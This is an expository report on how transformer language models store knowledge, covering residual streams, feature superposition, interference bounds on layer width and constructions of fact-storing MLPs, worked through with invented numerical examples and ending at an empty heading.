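# How Much a Language Model Knows and How Much Its Residual Stream Carries at Once

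## Background: what a transformer knows and what one vector carries

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which involve two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, of which a large model has billions, and after that they stay the same for every text. The activations are intermediate results that the network computes afresh for each text. If a model can name an athlete's sport when the prompt only mentions the athlete, the information must come from the weights, because nothing else carries over from training. But the weights affect the output only through the activations, and at any one stage of the computation, the activations for each word or word fragment are a single list of a few thousand numbers.

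In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) asks the usual question of how a network with only thousands of dimensions per layer can represent the millions of distinct concepts it seems to know. The question moves from what the whole network knows to what one layer represents, which are separate quantities. There are two more quantities to distinguish from these, and telling all four apart takes some knowledge of what happens inside a transformer.

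### Tokens, layers and a running sum

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Pythia-70m, a small open model and the worked example in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. For each token the model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The length of the list is called the width, written d here. It is in the hundreds in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every token position has its own vector, and the width stays the same from the first layer to the last.

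The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020). Each layer has two parts.

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes what proportion to take from that position and from each earlier one, then mixes in the information in those proportions. A token can receive information only from tokens to its left and, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, only from their vectors at the same depth in the stack.

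The other part is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a large table of weights to get a longer list, typically four times as long, whose entries are called neurons. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron (the classic one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged) and multiplies the result by a second table to return it to width d. MLPs hold about two thirds of the weights in the models that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*.

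Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result to it. If e is the vector that the model looked up for the token, and a₁, p₁, a₂, p₂ and so on are what attention and the MLP contribute in layers 1, 2 and onward, then after layer ℓ the vector at that position is

h = e + a₁ + p₁ + a₂ + p₂ + … + aₗ + pₗ.

This running sum is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes out the same sum, omitting a rescaling step between layers that changes little. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number* likens the contributions to tributaries flowing into a river. After the last layer, one more table of weights turns the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

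If a transformer's vectors have 4,000 entries, an MLP with four times as many neurons has two matrices of 16,000 by 4,000 entries, or 128 million weights in total, and the model has dozens of such layers. Each MLP acts on a vector of only 4,000 entries, so the weights can store much that is absent from any particular vector.

### Features

A single entry of the residual stream usually means nothing on its own. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match, and the model would behave exactly the same with entirely different entries. The rotation preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, so researchers look for meaning in directions.

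A feature is a property of the input that the model represents: that the text is in French, say, or that it is a question. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offer as another possible example a token that refers to a specific famous person. In the standard picture each feature has a fixed direction v and, on any given input, a strength s, which is zero when the feature is absent. The vector is the sum

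h = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₘvₘ,

in which most of the strengths are zero. To find out how strongly a feature is present, one takes the dot product of h with the feature's direction: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. For a direction of length one, this measures how far h reaches along it. The dot product of two perpendicular arrows is zero. Reading a feature off with one dot product is a linear readout, and it is a cheap operation for the next layer too, since multiplying a vector by a table of weights is just a large batch of dot products.

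There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three. The first counts any function of the input, but this makes a blend of "cat" and "car" as good a feature as either one. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything a network has learned that nobody has named. The third, which they tentatively prefer, counts properties for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses the first and broadest definition, treating a feature as a function that assigns a number to each text, so a feature exists whether or not any model represents it.

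The assumption that features are straight directions is also only partly right. Barez and colleagues cite much work on representations that are curved or spread over several interacting dimensions, and they treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings. Most counting arguments still rely on it because no alternative is as simple.

### Three directions in a plane

A plane can have at most two directions at right angles to each other, ordinary space at most three, and a d-dimensional space at most d. If all the features' directions are at right angles, each dot product returns the strength of its own feature, with no contribution from the others.

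A third feature can share the plane. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the most symmetric arrangement, three arrows of length one at 120 degrees to each other. The dot product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is on, at strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −½ and −½. The two negative values are errors, since those features are absent, but a ReLU sets them to zero, which makes the answer exactly right. If the first and second features are both on at strength 1, the readouts are ½, ½ and −1, and the ReLU leaves the right two features, each at half its true strength. If all three are on equally, the arrows cancel and the vector is zero, the same as for an input with no features, so no method of reading the vector can tell those two cases apart.

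Representing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition, and the error that one feature's direction causes in the reading of another is called interference. The benefit of superposition outweighs the interference when few features are on at once. Elhage and colleagues showed this with tiny networks trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the trained network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if two neighbours are on together, a readout of either gives 1.31 instead of 1, by Levine's calculation.

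These were toy networks with invented features. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. The usual evidence for it is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, but this can also happen in a network with no more features than neurons.

### Facts and the features they link

Here, a fact is an association that the model can recall, however it is worded, such as which sport a person plays. Each fact has three parts, which *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) writes as a triplet of name, attribute and value. It uses five sentence templates for each attribute, so "was born in", "was brought up in" and "originates from" all express the same triplet.

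Experiments of this kind go back to a set of synthetic biographies by Allen-Zhu and Li. Every invented person has a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city, and the number of facts is simply people times attributes. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the set because no fact in it follows from any other, which means that a correct answer shows recall and cannot be the product of reasoning. (In the version that *Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes there is one exception: the working city is wherever the employer has its headquarters. Even invented facts take some care to count.)

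From here on, this report uses a larger invented example. Suppose a model has learned 20 attributes for each of 10,000 people, and each attribute has 100 possible values. The model has then learned 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 facts.

These facts need about 12,000 features. About 10,000 are directions for people, such as "this token refers to Ines Kowal", and 20 × 100 = 2,000 are directions for values, such as "plays hockey" or "was born in Porto". The weights, rather than these directions, store the facts. For example, the model stores the fact that Ines Kowal plays hockey by having some MLP add the hockey direction to the running sum when the Kowal direction is active. The same hockey direction is used for every hockey player among the 10,000 people. Each value direction takes part in 100 facts on average, so 2,000 value directions are enough for 200,000 facts.

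Only some of these features are active together. A token that refers to Ines Kowal activates one person direction and, if the model retrieves everything it has about her, one value for each attribute, which makes at most 21 features. If the prompt then mentions someone else, that person's features appear at another token, in another vector.

### Four counts

The four numbers in the example describe different quantities. The width of 4,000 is an assumption carried over from the arithmetic above.

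| Count | What it counts | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stock | everything the model can produce from its weights, over all inputs: concepts, entities and facts | 200,000 facts, plus the people and values that they link |
| Layer dictionary (m) | feature directions that can appear at one given layer, over all inputs | about 12,000 |
| Load (k) | features active together at one layer and one token, on one input | at most 21 |
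| Width (d) | dimensions of the residual stream | 4,000 |

The stock belongs to the whole network, while the layer dictionary belongs to a single layer and can differ a lot between layers. In the first layers, before attention has combined "Ines" and "Kowal", there may be no person directions, and the value directions appear only after some MLP has written them. The figure of 12,000 is for a layer where both kinds can occur. The load can never exceed the layer dictionary, because the dictionary includes every direction that can be active at that layer. There is no such rule for the stock and the layer dictionary.

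People tend to use "capacity" for any of these, and for other things too. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities called capacity in the literature on superposition alone, including the ratio of features to dimensions, the number of distinct messages that a vector of limited precision can represent, and the width a particular method of reading requires.

### Which count forces directions to overlap

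At most 4,000 directions can be perpendicular to one another in 4,000 dimensions, so m and d alone guarantee that some of the 12,000 directions overlap.

Overlap is a relation between two directions, so it exists whether or not either feature is active, and a small load does not prevent it. The angle between the directions for Ines Kowal and some other person is the same whether the load is 21 or 1, but the load does affect how much damage the overlap does.

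Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between features. In alternating interference, one feature is present and another is absent, and the model has to avoid mistaking the first for a faint version of the second. In simultaneous interference, both are present and distort each other's readings, which is harder for a network to correct. Features that never occur together cause only alternating interference, and many pairs in the example are like this. A token refers to one person, so two person directions are never added together. Nobody has two birth cities, so the directions for Porto and Lisbon as places of birth are never added together either. Kowal's own direction and her 20 values do occur together, as do values of different attributes. But of all the possible ways to choose 21 features from 12,000, only 10,000 complete combinations of a person and all 20 values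 ever occur, one for each person.

Shi and colleagues note that having more directions than dimensions guarantees that at least one pair is not perpendicular. It does not guarantee that every feature overlaps another. Whether the strengths can still be read accurately depends on the load and the method of reading, and the bounds on the width that a layer needs account for both.

The number of facts a model stores does not by itself determine whether its directions must overlap. If the model's width grows from 4,000 to 12,000 dimensions and nothing else changes, all 12,000 directions fit at right angles, although the model still recalls 200,000 facts, almost 17 times its width. If the width instead stays at 4,000 and each person has only one attribute, the number of facts falls twentyfold, from 200,000 to 10,000. But the layer dictionary shrinks only from 12,000 to 10,100 directions (all the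 people, plus the 100 values of the remaining attribute), which is still well above 4,000, so some directions must overlap.

The figure of 12,000 depends on assuming a separate direction for every person. Suppose the 10,000 names are all the combinations of 100 first names and 100 surnames. A layer could then mark each person with two directions, one for the first name and one for the surname, and an MLP could respond to the pair. That takes 200 name directions and 2,000 value directions, 2,200 in all, which fit at right angles in 4,000 dimensions, so no directions at that layer need to overlap. The load rises by one, to 22, and the model still recalls the same 200,000 facts about the same 10,000 people. Elhage and colleagues remark that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one considers the features to be. The size of the layer dictionary depends on the same choice.

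Levine's version of the puzzle is therefore missing a premise. That a network seems to know millions of concepts describes what it has stored in total. This implies superposition at a layer only if that layer also has separate directions for more than d of those concepts, and counting what the model can recall can't show that it does.

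## How the width needed depends on active and possible features

When a layer has more feature directions than dimensions, the next layer can still use the features if it can read them accurately enough. The width needed for this depends mostly on the load k, the number of features active at once, and much less on m, the number of possible features.

### What a dot product returns

If all feature directions have length one, the dot product of the residual stream vector h with one of them, vᵢ, is

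vᵢ · h = sᵢ + Σ sⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ),

where the sum runs over every feature j other than i. The first term is the correct answer, and the sum is the interference: each other feature's strength times its overlap with vᵢ. The terms of inactive features are zero, so if 100 features out of a million are active, a reading contains at most 100 interference terms. Shi and colleagues write the same formula with one more term, for anything in the vector that the features leave unexplained.

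Garg and colleagues distinguish the direction that represents a feature from the vector that the next layer uses to read it, and the two can differ. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), so that they overlap by 0.6. The vector (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with "cat" and 0 with "happy", so it reads "cat" with no error, and (0, 1.25) does the same for "happy". Interference therefore depends on the overlap between a feature's readout vector and the other features' directions. Garg and colleagues even construct dictionaries in which all the feature directions nearly coincide and a linear readout still works. But once m exceeds d, no choice of readout vectors can remove all the interference.

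### Noise and overlap for random directions

Training sets the directions in a real model, and the usual starting point is to treat them as random. If we rotate the space so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their dot product is the first entry of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, and every entry has the same distribution, so each square is 1/d on average. The typical size of the dot product is therefore 1/√d, and its sign is negative as often as positive. For d = 4,096, the typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016.

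If all active features have strength 1, the interference in a reading is a sum of k such overlaps (k − 1 if the feature itself is active). Terms of random sign partly cancel. Their variances add up to k/d, so the typical noise is

√(k/d).

When active features differ in strength, the sum of their squared strengths replaces k, so one feature at strength 10 causes as much noise as 100 features at strength 1. Content that the next layer never reads also adds noise. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if the features a layer reads make up a quarter of the active directions, the width has to be four times what those features would need alone.

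The size of the dictionary matters for the largest overlap. In many dimensions, the overlap of two random directions follows a bell curve, and the chance that it exceeds some value t falls roughly as e^(−dt²/2). Among m directions, the expected number that overlap a given one by more than t is then about m times that, which drops to one at

t = √(2 ln m / d).

This is the largest overlap a given direction is likely to have. The largest overlap anywhere in the dictionary is √2 times as large, because there are about m²/2 pairs and squaring m doubles its logarithm. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, proved that this maximum approaches 2√(ln m / d) when ln m is small compared with d.

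| In 4,096 dimensions | m = one million | m = one billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical noise, k = 100 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Typical noise, k = 1,000 | 0.494 | 0.494 |
| Largest overlap with one given direction | 0.082 | 0.101 |
| Largest overlap among all pairs | 0.116 | 0.142 |

Increasing the number of possible features a thousandfold leaves the typical noise unchanged and raises the largest overlaps by 22%. The noise more than triples when ten times as many features are active at once.

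Solving Cai and Jiang's formula for m shows that about e^(dμ²/4) nearly perpendicular random directions fit in d dimensions if no two may overlap by more than μ. In 4,096 dimensions, this is about 28,000 directions for μ = 0.1 and 10 billion for μ = 0.15, and doubling the width squares the number. But by the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, any arrangement of many more than d directions has a largest overlap of at least about 1/√d. Packing also limits only the overlap between pairs, while reading a feature picks up interference from all active features at once, which capacity arguments based on packing alone leave out.

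### Errors on a typical input

At a noise level of 0.156, the number of errors depends on the threshold the next layer uses to separate active features from absent ones. Suppose 100 of a million features are active in 4,096 dimensions, each at strength 1, and the next layer counts a feature as on if its reading is above 0.5. A neuron can apply this threshold by subtracting a constant before its ReLU. An absent feature passes the threshold if its noise is more than 3.2 times the typical size. The chance of this is only 0.07%, but with a million features it produces about 690 false alarms, compared with 100 active features. A threshold of 0.7 works much better, giving about four false alarms and missing about three of the 100 active features.

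At a load of 1,000, no threshold helps. A threshold of 0.5 produces about 156,000 false alarms. Raising it to 1 still leaves about 21,000, and the layer then misses half of the active features.

With 100 active features out of a billion, a threshold of 0.5 gives about 690,000 false alarms, because their number is proportional to m. Getting back to 690 takes only 2.3 times the width. A bell curve falls off so steeply that the threshold just has to be 4.8 times the typical noise instead of 3.2. Offsetting a tenfold increase in active features takes ten times the width, because the noise depends on k/d.

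Reading every feature correctly is a stricter requirement. The largest of m noise values is about √(2 ln m) times the typical one, so it stays below a fixed tolerance only if the width is of order k log m. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proved a guarantee of this form. For a given active set and random directions, all m readings are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if d is at least

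(2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

This formula leaves out noise from other sources, which Vompa accounts for separately. With ε = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, 100 active features out of a million need about 15,300 dimensions. Increasing the possible features to a billion raises this to 20,800, while increasing the active features to 1,000 instead raises it to 152,900. The guarantee is somewhat conservative. In simulations with up to 24 active features and 512 dimensions, a bell-curve approximation predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare.

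Li and colleagues show that the width needed depends heavily on which failures matter. If only the fraction of wrong readings has to be small, the width only needs to be large compared with k, regardless of m. But a small fraction of a large dictionary can still be many errors, like the 690 above.

The same calculation can give the capacity of a fixed width, meaning how many features the dictionary can have before errors become likely. In 4,096 dimensions with 100 active features, the gap between "off" and "on" is 6.4 times the typical noise. The lowest of the 100 active readings will usually fall below 1 by about 2.3 times the noise, so an inactive reading has to reach 4.1 times the noise to match it. A draw from a bell curve is that high about once in 43,000 times, so the capacity is around 40,000 features. With 50 active features, it is more than 700 billion. With 200, the remaining gap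 is only 1.9 times the noise, and a few dozen inactive features are enough to cause an error. In the limit of very wide layers, Li and colleagues find that the logarithm of the capacity is proportional to d/k.

Suppose m features have random directions in d dimensions and k of them are active. If all m readings have to be right with a threshold of 0.5, the limit on k is about d/(8 ln m) when m is much larger than k. The logarithm comes from the m chances for a reading to go wrong, not from the size of a typical overlap. The typical overlap is 1/√d, so the sum of k overlaps with random signs stays below 1 for k < d, which is the condition for a single reading to be right. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result on nearly perpendicular directions, leads to an upper bound on overlaps of roughly √(8 ln m / d). Treating this bound as the typical overlap also gives k < d/(8 ln m), but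 the reasoning is wrong. For 100 features in 100 dimensions, it allows fewer than three to be active, even though all 100 fit at right angles.

### Guarantees for every input

A guarantee for typical inputs doesn't cover every set of active features. The reading for a given feature is most distorted when the active features are those whose directions overlap most with its own. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the 100 that overlap most with a given direction have an average overlap of about 0.062, all with the same sign. If those 100 features are active together, the reading for an absent feature is 6.2, about forty times the typical noise. Even the top seven alone produce a reading of about 0.5.

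Interference from such a set grows in proportion to k, while random interference grows as √k. If each overlap is about 1/√d, k of them add up to k/√d, so keeping the total below a fixed tolerance requires a width d proportional to k².

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) found the exact limit on the number of active features for the most even arrangement possible, in which all overlaps have the same size. In 4,096 dimensions that size is about 1/64. In the worst case, k active features raise the reading of an inactive feature to k/64, and the other k − 1 active features lower the reading of an active one to 1 − (k − 1)/64. A threshold can separate these two values only if k is at most 32. Arrangements this even exist only for some combinations of m and d. For random sets of active features, they can guarantee correct detection when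 the number active is at most of order d/log m and the directions are spread evenly enough.

These limits apply when each feature is read along its own direction. Garg and colleagues allowed any linear readout and looked for the smallest width at which one fixed set of readout vectors recovers all m feature strengths to within ε, whenever at most k features are active and their strengths lie between −1 and 1. A width of order k² log m is enough, and a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary.

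A width of order k² log m is enough to keep interference below ε. At most k features are active, so the interference is below k × ε/k = ε if the overlaps between directions are all below ε/k. Random directions have overlaps this small once the width is of order (log m)/(ε/k)², which is k² log m for a fixed ε.

The proof of necessity has to show that no choice of directions and readout vectors works with a smaller width. It uses a table with m rows and m columns that records how strongly each readout vector responds to each feature. The entries on the diagonal must be close to 1, because each readout vector has to detect its own feature. But the table is computed from vectors with only d entries, so its rank (the number of rows that are not combinations of others) is at most d. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table of low rank with ones on the diagonal must have some entries elsewhere that are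 not tiny. Garg and colleagues apply this to every sufficiently large group of features and find that each group contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.

Suppose we draw a line between every two features that interfere this much. Every large group of features contains at least one line, so Turán's theorem, a classic result on networks of points and lines, implies that there are a great many lines. If d is too small, some readout vector responds this strongly to at least 2k other features, and at least k of those responses have the same sign. When those k features are active together, the error exceeds ε, so the readout fails.

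Garg and colleagues prove that adding a threshold and any increasing function, such as a ReLU, does not change the order of the lower bound on width. This holds even though a ReLU could completely remove the negative errors for three directions in a plane.

Both bounds describe how the width grows, but they are poor guides to its actual value at the sizes used here. For 100 active features out of a million and an ε of 0.5, the constants from the proof give a width of about 2.2 million, although a million dimensions would be enough to put every direction at right angles. The lower bound applies only if ε is above √5 k^(3/2)/√m. For the same k and m, this threshold is 2.2, which is meaningless as a tolerance because strengths are at most 1. For a billion features, the threshold is 0.07, so the bound applies at an ε of 0.5. Garg and colleagues have in mind numbers of active features on the order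 of log m, which is about 14 for a million features and 21 for a billion.

Real text is neither random nor designed to cause errors. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together. If their directions are similar, each raises the reading of the other, but this usually does no harm because both are present. In a text about Christmas in July, the same overlap causes errors. A trained model could therefore do better than random directions on common combinations of features and worse on rare ones. Vompa notes that the link between these guarantees and how real language models work is still speculative.

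### Nonlinear decoders

The required width is quadratic because one fixed linear readout must succeed on every active set. Vompa's result shows that allowing rare failures reduces the width to order k log m. Dropping the requirement that the readout be linear also reduces the width, and does not require allowing failures.

This second result comes from compressed sensing, a field that Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others developed in the 2000s to reconstruct signals from few measurements. If d is of order k log(m/k), the feature directions in d dimensions can be chosen so that a decoder recovers every combination of up to k active features exactly. The decoder picks, from all lists of strengths that would produce the vector h, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Finding that list is an optimization problem that no single dot product can solve.

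The proof requires that any combination of up to 2k features produce a vector of roughly the length it would have if the directions were perpendicular. Two different combinations of up to k features then cannot produce the same h, because their difference involves at most 2k features and so has nonzero length. For any one set of 2k features, the probability that random directions violate this condition shrinks exponentially as d grows. The number of such sets is large, but its logarithm is only of order k log(m/k), so a width of that order makes it unlikely that any set violates the condition. A somewhat stricter version of the condition ensures that the smallest-sum decoder finds the right combination.

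Matching pursuit, another nonlinear method, shows more clearly how a decoder can avoid interference. It finds the feature with the strongest reading, subtracts that feature's contribution from h, and repeats on what is left. Each subtraction also removes the interference that the feature caused in the other readings.

Vompa tested this on activations from Qwen3-4B, an open language model, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Vompa allowed 32 active directions per vector and put the rewritten vectors back into the model. The model's prediction loss, originally 1.98, rose by 0.100 with an ordinary one-step encoder and by 0.041 with 32 steps of matching pursuit. But a different iterative method, which adjusts all the strengths together, did worse than the one-step encoder, raising the loss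 by 0.132 when run for 16 steps. Vompa suggests that matching pursuit does better because it removes the strongest features first, and a few features in language models are far stronger than the rest.

That experiment concerns a decoder outside the model. Inside a transformer, an MLP neuron takes only one dot product before its ReLU, so the linear bounds apply to a single layer reading the residual stream. Several layers in a row could in principle subtract and reread, but it is unknown how much language models do this. Separate limits apply to computing new features from the ones a layer reads.

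### Larger dictionary or larger load

Leaving out all constants, the formulas compare as follows.

| | k = 100, m = one million | k = 100, m = one billion | k = 1,000, m = one million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonlinear decoder, every active set: k ln(m/k) | 921 | 1,612 | 6,908 |
| Linear readout, typical active set: k ln m | 1,382 | 2,072 | 13,816 |
| Linear readout, every active set, lower bound: (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) | 20,000 | 35,000 | 1,000,000 |
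| Linear readout, every active set, upper bound: k² ln m | 138,155 | 207,233 | 13,815,511 |

The table is for comparing columns, not for finding the width a model would need, because it leaves out constants that can be large. A dictionary a thousand times as large raises every row by 50% to 75%. A load ten times as large raises the first row 7.5-fold, the second tenfold and the last a hundredfold. The lower bound on linear readout strictly applies only in the middle column, and the last entry in the bottom row is of no practical use, since a million features never need more than a million dimensions.

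An error in k therefore matters far more than an error in m. Overestimating the dictionary size m a thousandfold changes the required width by less than a factor of two, while a tenfold error in the load k changes it by a factor of about ten or more under most of these formulas. The loads of 100 and 1,000 are only illustrations, and the loads that real models carry have to be measured.

### Bits needed to name the active features

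The expression k log(m/k) also appears in a simpler count. The number of bits needed to specify which k of m features are active is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose them, which for k much smaller than m is close to

k log₂(m/k) + 1.44k.

Identifying which 100 features are active takes about 1,470 bits if there are a million possible features and about 2,470 bits if there are a billion. Identifying 1,000 active features out of a million takes about 11,400 bits. Specifying how strongly each feature is active takes additional bits.

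A vector of 4,096 numbers in a common 16-bit format has 65,536 bits, several times more than any of these amounts, so storage does not limit the load in these examples. A vector may contain enough information to identify every active feature and still be too noisy for a dot product to read them.

Width does not limit the number of bits either, unless the precision of each entry is also limited. If each feature has a different whole number from 1 to a million, the 100 active features can be encoded as the polynomial whose roots are their numbers. Its 100 coefficients identify the active set exactly, so 100 dimensions are enough, with no logarithmic factor. Li and colleagues describe a code of this type that uses 2k dimensions for k active features. But the last coefficient is, up to sign, the product of all 100 feature numbers and can have 600 digits, so a small relative error in it is enough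 to lose the set.

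## How facts are stored in MLP weights and read out when needed

To recall a fact, an MLP has to detect a combination of features, such as a person's name and a question about sport, and then add the answer's direction to the residual stream.

### One lookup, step by step

Suppose a model is given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and attention has brought three features together at the last token, each with strength 1: the first name Michael, the surname Jordan, and a question about sport. (A trained model may combine the two names earlier, at the name itself.) A single neuron can then supply the answer in three steps.

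1. The neuron has a row of weights in the MLP's first table, which acts as its key. If the key is the sum of the readout vectors for the three features, its dot product with the residual stream vector is 3, apart from interference.
2. The neuron subtracts a constant, say 2, and applies its ReLU, which leaves 1. For Michael Phelps, only the first name and the question about sport are active, so the result is 2 − 2 = 0. A question about Jordan's birthplace also gives 0. The neuron therefore responds only when all three features are present.
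3. The neuron also has a column of weights in the second table, which acts as its value. Here it is the direction for "basketball". The MLP multiplies this column by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream, where it raises the probability of the word "basketball".

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) builds on research going back to Geva and colleagues (2021) that describes the MLPs of trained models as key-value memories of this kind.

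A neuron like this is sensitive to interference. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the typical noise is 0.156 in a single readout and √3 times as much, or 0.27, in the sum of three. The safest constant to subtract is 2.5, halfway between two features present and three. Even so, the neuron would fire wrongly about 3% of the time when exactly two of its features are present.

The ReLU is essential because adding separate contributions from the first name and the surname can't produce every set of facts. Suppose Michael Jordan and Ines Kowal play basketball, while Michael Kowal and Ines Jordan swim. Let each name add a positive or negative amount to a score that is above zero for basketball and below zero for swimming. The amounts for Michael and Jordan must sum to more than zero, and so must those for Ines and Kowal, so all four amounts sum to more than zero. But the swimmers require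 Michael plus Kowal and Ines plus Jordan to be negative, so the same four amounts would also have to sum to less than zero, which is impossible.

### Why the model can't load every Michael

When the model reads "Michael", it hasn't yet read the words that identify which Michael is meant. One option would be to load the facts about every Michael into the vector at that token and select the right ones later.

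If the 10,000 people in the invented example have every combination of 100 first names and 100 surnames, 100 of them are called Michael, and the model stores 2,000 facts about them. If values are assigned at random, these 100 people have about 63 different values for each attribute, so loading all their facts would activate about 1,270 of the 2,000 value directions. The vector would then contain both "plays basketball" and "swims", but nothing in it would connect basketball to Jordan.

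Keeping the connections would require a separate direction for every combination of surname and value, such as "basketball, if the surname is Jordan". There are 200,000 combinations, and 2,000 of them would be active at once. With random directions in 4,000 dimensions, the typical noise would be 0.71, and simple thresholds already fail when the noise is 0.5.

The same problem arises in real models. GPT-2 stores many facts about both Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps, but by a rough estimate from sparse autoencoders, it represents only 30 to 100 features at a time. The facts have to stay in the weights until the context determines which to retrieve.

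### More facts than neurons

Using one neuron per fact would be very wasteful. In a model of width 4,000, each neuron has 8,000 weights, half in its key and half in its value. If an attribute has 100 possible values, specifying one takes only log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A single MLP would also have too few neurons, since the invented example has 200,000 facts and one of its MLPs has 16,000 neurons.

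Counting gives a lower limit on the number of weights. If each of F facts can have any of V values, there are V^F possible sets of facts, and the network needs a different setting of its weights for each. With b bits per weight, W weights have at most 2^(bW) settings, so bW must be at least F log₂ V. If there are as many values as facts, W is at least of order F log F. The 200,000 facts require at least 1.33 million bits. At two bits per weight, this is about 660,000 weights, the number in 83 neurons.

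Dugan and colleagues describe a simple network that shows how neurons can share this work. It uses a gated MLP, the type in most current models. Each neuron takes two dot products with the input vector, applies a nonlinear function to one of them (the gate) and multiplies the result by the other. Suppose each first name and each surname has its own dimension, and a person's vector is 1 in the dimension of the first name, −1 in that of the surname and 0 elsewhere. The gate of the "Ines" neuron applies a ReLU to the Ines dimension, so it is 1 for anyone called Ines and 0 for everyone else. The neuron's other set of weights has one entry per surname. For Ines Kowal, the second dot product is the Kowal entry with its sign reversed, so the designer can make the neuron output any number for her by choosing that entry.

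So 100 neurons, one for each first name, can return a freely chosen number for each of 10,000 people. To store which of 100 sports each person plays, we can give each sport its own code of seven digits, each 1 or −1, since there are 128 such codes. Seven sets of 100 neurons then return the seven digits for the person named. The dot product of a code with itself is 7, and with any other code it is at most 5, so the MLP's output table can give the correct sport the highest score. This takes 700 neurons for 10,000 facts. Twenty attributes take 14,000 neurons, which fit in one MLP and store all 200,000 facts.

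Each fact here uses seven one-bit entries, close to the minimum of 6.6 bits. The network still has far more than 83 neurons because each neuron uses only a small part of its weights.

### A construction for general inputs

Real names do not each have their own dimension, so Dugan and colleagues generalized the design to almost any set of input vectors, using an MLP with two parts.

The encoder turns each input into a short code for its answer. Its gates have random weights, so each input opens them in a different pattern. Once the gates are fixed, the output depends linearly on the encoder's remaining weights. Getting one number in the code right for F inputs therefore means solving F linear equations, which have a solution for nearly all inputs if there are at least F of these remaining weights. Each number in the code requires about 2F weights, including those in the gates.

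The decoder is a table of random weights that expands the code into a vector of width d. This vector only needs a larger dot product with the correct answer's direction than with any other answer's. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a code of order log V numbers is long enough for this. The whole MLP then needs on the order of F log V weights, or F log F if there are as many values as facts, which grows at the same rate as the lower limit. Without the code, the encoder would have to produce all d numbers of the output, which would take on the order of dF weights.

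The best earlier guarantee, by Nichani and colleagues in 2024, required more parameters by a factor of a logarithm raised to the eleventh power. In experiments, the new MLPs needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than that earlier design. MLPs trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce errors, needed about 20 times fewer than the new MLPs. Parameter counts grew at the same rate in both, but the new construction leaves much of the efficiency of training unexplained.

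### How the answers' directions affect capacity

The number of weights also depends on how easily the answers' directions can be told apart, which Dugan and colleagues call decodability, ρ. An answer's lead over a competitor is the difference between their scores divided by the distance between their vectors. For each answer, they take the output of length one that makes its smallest lead over any competitor as large as possible. The lowest of these values across all answers is ρ.

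The best output is often different from the answer's own vector. Suppose the correct answer has the vector (1, 0) and another answer has (2, 0). An output of (1, 0) gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the other a score of 2, so the wrong answer is selected. With an output of (−1, 0), the scores are −1 and −2, so the correct answer scores higher.

The construction needs a number of weights proportional to 1/ρ². If all answers have vectors of length one and no two overlap by more than μ, then ρ is at least √((1 − μ)/2). This lower bound is 0.71 for perpendicular directions and 0.22 for a largest overlap of 0.9, so the upper limit on the number of weights is ten times as high in the second case. However, the largest overlap explained only about 10% of the variation in the size that trained MLPs needed, while ρ explained more than 97%.

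Stretching the space to move crowded answers apart made the constructed MLPs up to 32 times smaller for the least decodable answers. But these MLPs were harder for a transformer to use, because small changes in their inputs produced larger changes in their outputs.

### Interference between stored facts

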